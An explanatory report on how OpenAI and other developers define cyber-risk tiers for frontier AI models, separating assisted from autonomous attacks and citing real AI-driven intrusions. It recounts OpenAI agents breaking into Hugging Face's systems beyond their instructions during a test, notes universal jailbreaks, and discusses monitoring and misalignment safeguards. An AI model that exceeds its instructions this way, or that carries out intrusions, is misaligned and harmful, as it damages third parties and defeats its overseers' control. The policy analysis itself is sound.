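# Cyber-Risk Tiers for Frontier AI Models: Where Assisted Attacks End and Autonomous Ones Begin

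## What cyber-risk tiers are and what a cyberattack involves

A cyber-risk tier is a level of cyberattack ability that an AI developer defines in advance, together with the safeguards it promises to have in place for any model that reaches that level. Developers of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, publish these tiers in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Each tier has a threshold, a written condition that a model either meets or does not. The developer tests a new model, compares the results with the thresholds and assigns a tier. The tier determines what the developer must do before releasing the model and, at the highest tier, before training it further.

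OpenAI sets two such tiers in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), High and Critical. Roughly, a High model removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale. Without a person guiding the steps, a Critical model can find and use unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a stated goal. Telling the tiers apart takes some knowledge of what attackers do and which parts they find hard.

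### Flaws and the methods that use them

Suppose a company makes a program for viewing photographs. Every photo file begins with the picture's size, and the program sets aside that much of the computer's memory. The programmer forgot to check that the rest of the file fits the space. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to gain access or control. If the data doesn't fit, the excess spills into the neighbouring memory, and the program usually just crashes.

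A skilled attacker may be able to go beyond a crash and build a picture whose overflow makes the viewer run instructions the attacker chose. This working method is called an exploit. Developing one can take far longer than finding the flaw, and it tends to happen in steps. The attacker first gains partial abilities, such as reading memory that should be out of reach or changing a single value in it. Security researchers call these abilities exploit primitives. A single primitive may not give control of the program, but an exploit is made up of them.

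The photo viewer's flaw is a memory-safety error, a class of vulnerability in which a program mishandles where its data sits in memory. Many programs contain such errors, and each error usually needs its own exploit. Other classes have little in common with this one. For example, finding a flaw in how a website checks passwords requires different knowledge, so a model's success in breaking the photo viewer is only weak evidence that it could break the website.

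The flaw is a zero-day while the company that maintains the viewer doesn't know about it. No fix exists, so even a fully updated computer is open to attack. Once the company has announced the flaw, usually with a fix, it becomes an N-day, where N is the number of days since disclosure. N-days stay useful to attackers because many owners install fixes late, and because anyone can study the fix to learn where the flaw was. The distinction makes a large difference when testing a model, because a model that receives a description of an N-day can skip the search for a flaw and start on the exploit.

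Suppose the operating system runs the viewer inside a sandbox, a confined area that keeps a program from touching the rest of the machine. The attacker can use the picture to take over the viewer, but needs a second exploit to leave the sandbox and may need a third to go from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's. Exploits joined in this way form an exploit chain. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes two real exploit chains that its GPT-6 Astra model built. The first began with a browser opening a file and ended with commands running on the underlying computer. The second began in an unprivileged account and ended with access to "root", the account with full control.

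A sandbox helps make a target hardened, which means that the target has current patches and strong defences, but nobody has settled how strong they must be. The term can describe both a fully updated phone and a company network that security staff watch at night, although methods that defeat the phone's defences may not work against the network's. Both of OpenAI's tiers use some version of the word, so much of the argument over particular models depends on what it means.

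### From a way in to the goal

An exploit is seldom the whole of an attack. Say the attacker wants the client records of an architects' firm whose staff use the photo viewer. The work would go roughly like this:

1. The attacker studies the firm: which programs it runs, who works there, who is likely to open a picture from a stranger.
2. The attacker prepares a way in. It may be an exploit for the viewer, but a stolen password or a convincing email can serve as well.
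3. An employee opens the picture, and the attacker now controls one laptop.
4. The attacker gains fuller rights on the laptop and moves from it to other machines, a step known as lateral movement.
5. The attacker works out which files are worth having, then copies, locks or destroys them.

At every stage, the attacker also has to stay unnoticed and change plans when a defender reacts, for instance by cutting the laptop off from the network. Real attacks skip stages, repeat them and return to earlier ones.

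Expert labour has been scarce at some of these points and fairly cheap at others. OpenAI gave an early account of the differences in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the document. It described carrying out an attack as a scarce skill that people generally learn from experience. It gave little weight to discovering individual vulnerabilities, reasoning that harm comes from turning a flaw into an exploit and using it on a target. It added that weaker flaws were already cheap to buy on exploit markets, so help in finding more of them would not relieve a real shortage. By contrast, OpenAI thought that a model that produced exploits against hardened platforms, such as one that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner, would be useful to attackers at many levels of skill.

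By February 2026, OpenAI had reviewed past incidents that caused severe harm. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, reports that every one of them required three skills: discovering advanced exploits that work in practice, automating an attack from start to finish, and performing consistently. Consistency matters because an attacker who succeeds one time in ten leaves nine failures for a defender to notice, and cannot easily run the same operation against hundreds of victims.

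AI models have acquired some of these skills faster than others. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, graded security tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks, which require under a year's experience. Two years later, the best models succeeded about half the time, and one had completed a few tasks that normally require ten or more years of experience. The institute also tested models on multi-step attacks in a simulated network called a cyber range. Models could increasingly complete the easiest of the first three stages, but success at the second and third stayed low. The security firm Irregular found similarly uneven skills in its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex. The model eased bottlenecks in vulnerability research and exploitation, but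 it was weak at long-range planning and reasoning about evasion, and it completed none of the scenarios in a test called CyScenarioBench.

Newer models have surpassed those scores, but the unevenness matters for any classification. When a developer has to choose a tier, its model may be much better at making exploits than at running an operation, or the reverse.

### Why safeguards depend on the tier

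OpenAI's safety framework covers only severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most everyday computer crime falls far below that. For each area it tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself), OpenAI works out how a model could lead to such harm, then sets thresholds for the abilities that would make it possible. Anthropic and Meta publish similar frameworks, and OpenAI acknowledges drawing on both.

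Applying a developer's strictest safeguards to every model would take substantial resources and hinder people who defend computers, since they do much of the same work as attackers. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that the added checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI put the computing power needed for its expanded internal monitoring at roughly a fifth of what the monitored models use. Tiers let a company hold off on such safeguards until a model's abilities call for them. They also give it a reason to prepare early, because stronger security takes months to build, and they set the conditions for requiring safeguards before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date.

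The two tiers differ most in when the safeguards must be ready. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the current scheme, describes High capability as something that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as something that could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, but for a Critical model it also requires them during development, even if it never plans a release. A Critical model can do damage inside the laboratory if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it acts outside its instructions during a test. OpenAI's agents acted outside their instructions in the summer of 2026, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation.

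OpenAI grades its own models. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The tiers have no direct legal force. The company has a separate document for its duties under the European Union's AI Act and a California law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

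### Capability and the risk that remains

A tier describes what a model can do, not how dangerous it is once its developer has added safeguards. To measure capability, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, with good tools and generous settings, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance from the model. Trying to bring out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. The danger that remains after refusals, monitoring and limits on access is called residual risk. OpenAI covers capability in a Capabilities Report and residual risk in a separate Safeguards Report.

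OpenAI's 2023 framework scored each model twice on a single scale of low, medium, high and critical, first without safeguards and then with them. A model could score high without safeguards and medium with them, and OpenAI could release it if the second score was medium or lower. Since 2025, High and Critical have referred to capability alone. Safeguards therefore don't change a Critical model's tier, but OpenAI may judge the model fit for release if they are good enough.

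This is how OpenAI could announce on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates are evidence about residual risk, but even a rate of 100% would not change Astra's tier.

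Nor can anyone infer a model's capability from its resistance to attacks, or the reverse. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a general capability test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. Resistance seemed to depend on how much work the developer had put into defences. The institute had also found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply with a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system it tested. A classification that relied on refusals would therefore depend on a safeguard that skilled attackers have so far been able to bypass.

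### From the first framework to the first Critical model

OpenAI published its first framework on 18 December 2023 and considered its estimates of the levels speculative at the time. The revision of 15 April 2025 dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which had not affected decisions. OpenAI said then that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

OpenAI's models improved quickly in 2025 at capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports the company's own figures of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. By December OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High tier.

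GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold, but was acting because it could not rule the possibility out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, overstated what the company had established when he called it the first model that "hits" High, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

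In July, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, below Critical. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had not yet made its promised update to the framework, and on 18 August it still described the update as future work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covered the plan. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

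Anyone classifying a model must decide whether it meets a written threshold and show why, as OpenAI had to on each of these dates. The evidence may establish that the model meets the threshold, as OpenAI concluded about Astra in September. It may instead support a rule-out, a documented argument that the model does not meet the threshold, which OpenAI needed for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the evidence does neither, the developer can make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as belonging to the higher tier because the developer cannot show otherwise. OpenAI did this in February and again in early August.

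## What the written thresholds say

OpenAI defines each of its two cyber thresholds in a single sentence with two conditions, and a model that meets either condition is in that tier. One condition covers making exploits, and the other covers running a whole operation. OpenAI published the wording in April 2025 and still used the Critical conditions almost word for word when it assessed GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026.

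| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Making exploits | "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", in many hardened critical systems, with no human intervention |
| Running an operation | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", starting from nothing more than a high-level goal |

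### Where High ends and Critical begins

The High threshold begins with a general requirement that the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck is anything that keeps attackers from doing more, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits. OpenAI introduces the two High conditions with "including by", which leaves unclear whether they are the only ways to reach the tier or just examples. If they are examples, a model could also reach High by removing another bottleneck, for instance by negotiating ransoms with hundreds of victims at once.

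The exploit condition for High doesn't mention zero-days. "Operationally relevant" presumably means useful in a real attack, and exploits for known flaws (N-days) can be useful too. A model could therefore reach High without discovering an unknown flaw if it turned each new security fix into a working exploit within the hour, before most owners had installed the fix. Critical requires a working exploit for an unknown flaw.

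The High threshold already includes automating an operation from end to end, so the line between High and Critical is not the line between assisted and autonomous attacks. Suppose an attacker wants the client records of an architects' firm and tells a model only to get them. The model emails the staff, takes over a laptop through a known flaw, moves through the network and copies the files. The operation was autonomous because nobody guided the steps. If the firm counts as reasonably hardened, the model has met the High threshold. It hasn't met the Critical one, because nothing about the attack was new and the firm's defences were ordinary.

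An assisted attack can't put a model in OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity, because both Critical conditions exclude a person who guides the work. Autonomy is necessary but not sufficient. A model that helped a skilled team break into dozens of hardened systems, with the team stepping in occasionally, would fall outside the wording of Critical even if it did as much damage as an autonomous attack. In biology, by contrast, a model can be Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

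OpenAI's shorter accounts of the Critical threshold can leave out some of this detail. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI explained that the models fell short of Critical because they could not carry out "autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". A model that can't carry out such attacks at all can't do so with a novel strategy, so this finding shows that the models didn't meet the operation condition. Whether they met the exploit condition has to be assessed separately.

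OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses its legal duties, repeats the High wording as Tier 2 and the Critical wording as Tier 3, and adds examples to each. Tier 1 covers help equivalent to public resources, and technical assistance with known methods. A Tier 2 model can run long stealthy campaigns or short aggressive ones, consistently enough to spread damage or avoid discovery, and can show "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting flaws. A Tier 3 model discovers and exploits unknown flaws autonomously, directs its own campaigns, adapts to hardened defences and keeps an operation going without human intervention.

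These examples suggest that a person may still choose the plan at High while the model executes it. That would bring the tiers closer to the obvious summary, but the current High threshold doesn't limit automation to execution. Elsewhere, the Preparedness Framework defines "long-range autonomy" as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human", so OpenAI evidently thought an undirected attack could belong to High.

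### Zero-days in the High tier

In December 2025, when OpenAI began planning as though each new model could be High, it described the tier in different words. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) sets out two ways for a model to be High. The model can build remote exploits that work on unknown flaws in "well-defended systems", or it can "meaningfully assist" people who are carrying out complicated, hard-to-detect break-ins at companies or industrial sites, with real-world effects. A remote exploit works over a network, without prior access to the machine.

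The blog post's explanation sets a higher bar for exploits than the framework does, because it adds zero-days and strong defences. Its bar for operations is much lower, because it requires only meaningful assistance rather than end-to-end automation. Classifying models by the blog post would therefore give different results from using the framework.

On exploits, the post comes very close to the Critical threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI explained in plain language that Astra was Critical because it could find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". There is no obvious difference between a well-defended system and a well-protected one, so the remaining differences are how many systems the model can break and how much a person contributes.

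OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group applies the framework, not the post, so the framework should prevail where the two conflict. The post is still evidence of how OpenAI understood High seven months before it classified GPT-5.6 Sol. On that understanding, one working zero-day exploit against a strong target is not enough to make a model Critical.

### Five loose expressions

"Many" could refer to computers or to products. A single exploit for a popular browser may work on millions of computers, but the browser is still one product. OpenAI's description of the risk, printed beside the threshold, refers to "exploits for all software", which suggests counting products. Exploits for two or three products would then be weak evidence that a model meets the threshold, unless the products differed enough to suggest that the model could exploit others too. "Critical systems" is also unclear, since it could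 mean hospitals and power stations, or any software that much else depends on. The same description mentions military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" for High and "hardened" for Critical, so the difference between the tiers depends partly on the word "reasonably". It doesn't specify a patch level, which defences are in place, or whether anyone is watching the network. Monitoring matters because a model might break into a well-built network that nobody is watching, but be caught within minutes if someone were. An assessor can at least state which defences were switched on and whether people could react, and then argue that the tested network fits OpenAI's term.

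Security teams grade flaws by the damage they allow, commonly from low to critical. "All severity levels" probably means that the model's exploits must include flaws of the most severe kind. Read literally, the phrase would also require exploits of minor flaws, so a model that exploited only critical ones would miss the threshold, which OpenAI is very unlikely to have intended. The phrase doesn't appear in OpenAI's plain-language explanations of Astra's classification.

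The hardest word to interpret is "novel". OpenAI's examples of novel operations are those that use "novel zero-days or novel methods of command-and-control" (ways to send orders to machines the attacker has already taken over). If a new zero-day is enough, any complete attack that uses one has a novel strategy, and the operation condition adds little to the exploit condition beyond carrying out the attack. If the plan itself has to be new, most human attackers would fail the condition because they largely reuse familiar steps, and an assessor would need to know everything that attackers had tried before.

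OpenAI's examples support the easier reading, but its general definition of Critical supports the stricter one because it requires "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". However, OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if existing tools could not produce it at the same scale, for the same cost or when used by the same attacker. By that test, a familiar kind of attack could count as new if a lone amateur could carry it out a thousand times.

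OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to act "without human intervention". Someone still has to pick the model, connect its tools and start the run, and OpenAI allows for this by referring to a "tool-augmented" model. After the start, the wording is strict, much more so than "without a person guiding each step". An expert who restarts a stalled run, or chooses which of five suspected flaws the model should pursue, intervenes without guiding each step. Choosing the flaw also supplies a judgement that the model may lack. An evaluator who used the looser phrase could therefore classify a model as Critical on evidence that the threshold excludes.

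### What each tier requires

For a model that reaches the High threshold, OpenAI requires security controls against theft during development and safeguards against misuse before public release. It also requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, before large-scale use inside the company.

OpenAI accepts several kinds of argument that its safeguards are good enough. On misuse, it can argue that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. On misalignment, one accepted argument is that the model can't carry out harmful tasks autonomously. OpenAI could hardly argue this for a model it had rated High for automating whole cyber operations.

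At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not define that standard. Its appendix describes the practices OpenAI requires for High models and gives example safeguards only for that level. The extra protection during development also applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so the duty can begin before OpenAI finds that a model has reached that level.

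OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, so on 7 August 2026 it introduced isolated test environments, restrictions on network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. By 18 August, OpenAI was monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Staff who received the most serious alerts had 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

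OpenAI had also paused some training after the Hugging Face incident, and kept its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also required Astra-based models to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, and restricted them for an initial period before making them more widely available to staff as coding agents.

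It is hard to judge whether this satisfied the instruction to halt. On 1 September OpenAI described the protection it thought a Critical model needed against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, but the framework offers nothing to compare that description with. The High tier has the same problem. The newsletter commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls even that tier's standard "super vague", because "sufficiently minimize the risk" would be the right requirement for any dangerous level of capability. That criticism is fair of the general wording, although the appendix lists concrete practices for securing High models.

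OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

Since Astra's release, OpenAI has proposed safety requirements that don't depend on a model's cyber tier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that every frontier reinforcement learning run should have structured safety documentation before it continues. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. If OpenAI builds these ideas into its framework, a model's tier will have less effect on how the company may train it.

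### What changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI rewrote the High cyber threshold in 2025, although its list of key changes doesn't mention this. Under the 2023 framework, a model was High if it could develop proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention, or if it could carry out an operation from end to end when given a detailed strategy. Under the 2025 version, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and the exploit condition no longer mentions hardened targets or human intervention.

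The current High threshold also omits the detailed strategy and does not specify who does the planning. This removes a fairly clear boundary between High and Critical, because in the old High condition a person supplied the plan, whereas a Critical model has to devise its own from a goal.

OpenAI also stopped measuring safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard individually.

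OpenAI used to track "Model Autonomy" as a separate category. In 2025 it split the category into AI self-improvement, which has High and Critical thresholds, and two areas that it only researches: long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and survive. Models no longer receive a level for autonomy in general, so the cyber thresholds have to cover autonomy in cyberattacks.

Misalignment, by contrast, gets more attention in the new framework. The old one had a single sentence on it, according to the same newsletter commentary, while the new one requires safeguards against misalignment even for large-scale internal use of a High model.

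### How other developers draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write threat scenarios that name the attacker, the flaws and techniques used, the stages of the attack and the likely impact. Thresholds written that way would be easy to compare across companies, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have not done this.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber level. A model reaches it by giving attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is the extra ability an attacker gains from the model, compared with a world without generative AI. The level is based on uplift and has no condition about autonomy, so a model that attacked entirely by itself would count only to the extent that it raised the expected harm.

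Google calls this a Critical Capability Level. Despite the name, it is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. In April 2026, Google added a lower kind of level for risks that are significant but not severe, though it did not set one for cyber.

When a model reaches the cyber level, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before external release, but not for internal use or further development. For the model's weights, it recommends a security level called 2+, which is based on a scale from the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google judged that the benefits of stricter security would probably not justify the lost innovation, because automated defence and social adaptation could reduce the harm from a theft. OpenAI calls for halting development at Critical, which reflects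 a much more pessimistic view of what a model could do before release.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no cyber threshold, so no level of hacking skill by itself triggers a duty under the policy. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic deals with legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents, so the gap doesn't mean that the company ignores cyber risk.

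Anthropic's policy used to have firmer consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version paired capability levels with required safeguards, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The company replaced that design in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

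Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published frameworks, which the table below leaves out.

| Threshold | Capability | Help or autonomy | Attacker | Target | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks, for instance by automating operations or the exploitation of useful flaws | Both | Not stated | Reasonably hardened, for operations | Security controls during development; misuse safeguards before release; misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use |
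| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits, or novel attacks from a stated goal | Autonomy | Not stated | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | Halt until a Critical standard exists; safeguards during development and before release |
| OpenAI, Tiers 2 and 3 | Same as High and Critical | Same as High and Critical | Small organisations in Tier 2; not stated in Tier 3 | Same as High and Critical | No deployment unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
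| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Help | Not stated | Not stated | Safety case before external release; security level 2+ recommended |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold | None | None | None | None specific to cyber |

OpenAI's Critical and Tier 3 are the only pair that can be compared directly, because their wording is the same, but the frameworks differ on how severe the harm must be. The Frontier Governance Framework covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below what the Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm.

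OpenAI's High threshold and Google's cyber level are roughly comparable, since both depend on whether a model would let attackers do more. But a model that automated attacks on ordinary companies would meet OpenAI's threshold and might not meet Google's, if Google found that defenders would adapt quickly enough to prevent severe additional harm. OpenAI can assess much of its threshold by watching the model work, whereas Google also has to forecast how attackers and defenders will behave.

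OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at Google or Anthropic. A Google model that reached Google's cyber level could be High or Critical on OpenAI's scale. An Anthropic model could match Astra's abilities without crossing any cyber threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. The lack of a Critical label on a competitor's model is therefore not evidence that the model is weaker.

### Judgement or numbers

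OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for its automated tests in advance, but it doesn't publish them in the framework. Meeting one of these "indicative thresholds" is a sign that a model may have reached a tier. If the model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it isn't High or Critical. The group also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were, and can ask for deeper research by experts.

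Anthropic gives the main reason for leaving room for judgement, which is that AI is developing too fast for a company to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores nearly tripled in three months of 2025, so a pass mark that seemed demanding in August could have been useless by November. A fixed pass mark also gives a developer whose model scores just below it a reason to stop looking for better tools and prompts, although OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Some of what matters, such as whether a strategy is novel, is also hard to count.

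The argument for numerical thresholds starts with developers grading their own models. If a threshold is loosely worded, a company with a launch date can honestly settle on the convenient reading, and an outsider can't show that it is wrong. The newsletter commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that Google's framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is, and would prefer third parties to decide whether a company's arguments are adequate.

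The same companies have also set numerical thresholds for capabilities that are harder to measure than hacking, where testers can check whether an exploit runs. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement requires a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if models could replace its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

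For the exploit condition, the case for using numbers is stronger than the case against. For example, a developer could commit in advance to a test that requires the model to produce working exploits for unknown flaws in five of ten fully patched products, chosen by outsiders from different categories, with no human message after the start. The figures are arbitrary, but people could dispute them before the test, when nobody knew which answer would delay a launch. A model that passed would be placed in the tier. If it failed, the developer would still have to argue that the model belonged outside the tier, since better tools might change the result.

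Complete operations are harder to treat this way because the outcome depends on the network and how its defenders react. For these operations, the developer can fix the conditions in advance, including the defences, the staff on duty and the exact instruction the model receives. Experts, preferably ones the developer doesn't employ, would still have to judge whether the model's strategy was novel.

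## What separates an assisted attack from an autonomous one

Few real attacks are purely assisted or purely autonomous. A person may pick the victim and leave everything else to a model, or a model may pick the victims and then fail to break into any of them. Five questions describe an attack better than either label:

1. Who chooses the direction, and who rescues the model from dead ends?
2. Is the flaw already known, a new instance of a known class, or a new class?
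3. How well defended is the target?
4. Is the result a crash, an exploit primitive, a full exploit chain or a completed operation?
5. How often does the attack work, against how many targets, and at what cost?

### Direction and rescue

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42 investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware case in which AI agents did about two weeks of human work in under ten hours. The agents mapped a company's network, collected passwords from its code and stole the keys to its cloud AI services, changing their plans as results came in. They carried out the attack largely autonomously, but the attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions.

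The time a person spends on an attack is a poor measure of what they contribute. Thirty seconds of an expert's judgement may save the model days of wasted work. Another person may approve every step without reading anything, and the model would have done equally well alone. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by replacing the person with automatic approval and checking whether the attack still succeeds.

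A model can also run unattended without being capable. Unit 42 investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who connected the Chinese model DeepSeek to an agent program and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. The agent looked for vulnerable targets, found exploit tools and started attacks without human intervention. According to UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, it tried more than 460 targets and compromised none. The attacker broke into all three confirmed victims by hand.

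The DeepSeek operation was autonomous because the attacker set it up that way, whereas a tier depends on what a model can accomplish when it works autonomously. Similarly, if attackers approve each step, that doesn't prove the model needed their approval. Real incidents can therefore prove that a model can do something alone, but seldom that it can't.

### New flaws and new classes of flaw

A model that discovered the photo viewer's overflow would have found a new instance of a known class of flaw, one that programmers have been introducing for decades.

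New classes of flaw are much rarer. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits the guesses processors make about upcoming instructions to run faster. It affected most modern processors, and few people had been looking for mistakes of that kind. Researchers then found many variants. Defenders have tools that search for known classes of flaw and general protections that make them harder to exploit, but they may have neither for a new class.

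OpenAI's Critical threshold requires zero-day exploits or novel attack strategies, but it doesn't require a new class of vulnerability. A model that found ordinary memory errors in many hardened systems and exploited them unaided would meet the exploit condition. When OpenAI placed Astra in the tier, it cited previously unknown flaws that the model had turned into working exploit chains, and didn't claim that any of the flaws belonged to a new class. A developer who kept a model out of Critical because it "only finds familiar kinds of bug" would be applying a stricter test than OpenAI's.

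### Novelty and autonomy come apart

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026), the team that tracks attackers for Google, reported on a campaign run by people who had a new exploit. It was the first zero-day exploit in criminal hands that Google believed had been developed with AI. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes the flaw as a logic error in a popular system administration tool, which accepted something without the necessary check. The flaw was new but belonged to a familiar class. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, though Techzine notes that attackers needed valid login details first. The criminals had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have stopped them.

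Six months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the opposite combination in a system Google named exploit_agent. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that the system continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security fix. It works out what the fix repaired, drafts an exploit and runs it automatically. Google's analysts found it on an exposed server alongside data from victims. They think attackers may prefer N-days to zero-days for this kind of work, because a fix limits how much code the model has to study.

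How much of the attack ran unattended is less certain. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that no person took part at any stage of the intrusion, but the Google passage it quotes covers only "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Somebody also had to build the system and supply the keys to its AI accounts. Even if the whole intrusion ran unattended, exploit_agent exploited flaws that vendors had already fixed, so it is not evidence of the zero-day ability that Critical requires. It closely fits the High exploit condition because it automated the exploitation of flaws useful in real attacks.

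Most known misuse involves little novelty. Paubox, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, reports that techniques with one or no known precedent made up under 2.5% of observations. That figure reflects what attackers have asked models to do, and the models may be capable of much more.

### Defences, completeness and reliability

An important target can be poorly defended. A tax office, for example, can hold every citizen's records and run software that nobody has updated for years. Defences also vary within a single target. In the ransomware case, the agents got through several layers of security, but a rule that restricted changes to the company's code stopped them from planting backdoors in its cloud configuration. An assessor should therefore record which defences the model overcame at each step, instead of classing the whole target as hardened or not.

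OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and "pieces of exploits", which are worth much less than a completed attack. If an operation has five steps and a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all five only about a third of the time. A person who fixes the one step that fails can make the same model look far more reliable, so evaluators have to record human fixes along with the results.

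Most attackers have used models for the early stages. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. About 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, and they scored about ten points above average on the study's 100-point risk scale.

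A low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) describes a campaign that attacked more than 1,200 websites and breached roughly one company for every twelve sites. Researchers put the total cost at about $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). That is a good return for a criminal who doesn't care which companies are breached. A spy targeting one particular ministry can't use the same method, because the failed attempts would probably alert its staff.

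### The 2025 espionage campaign

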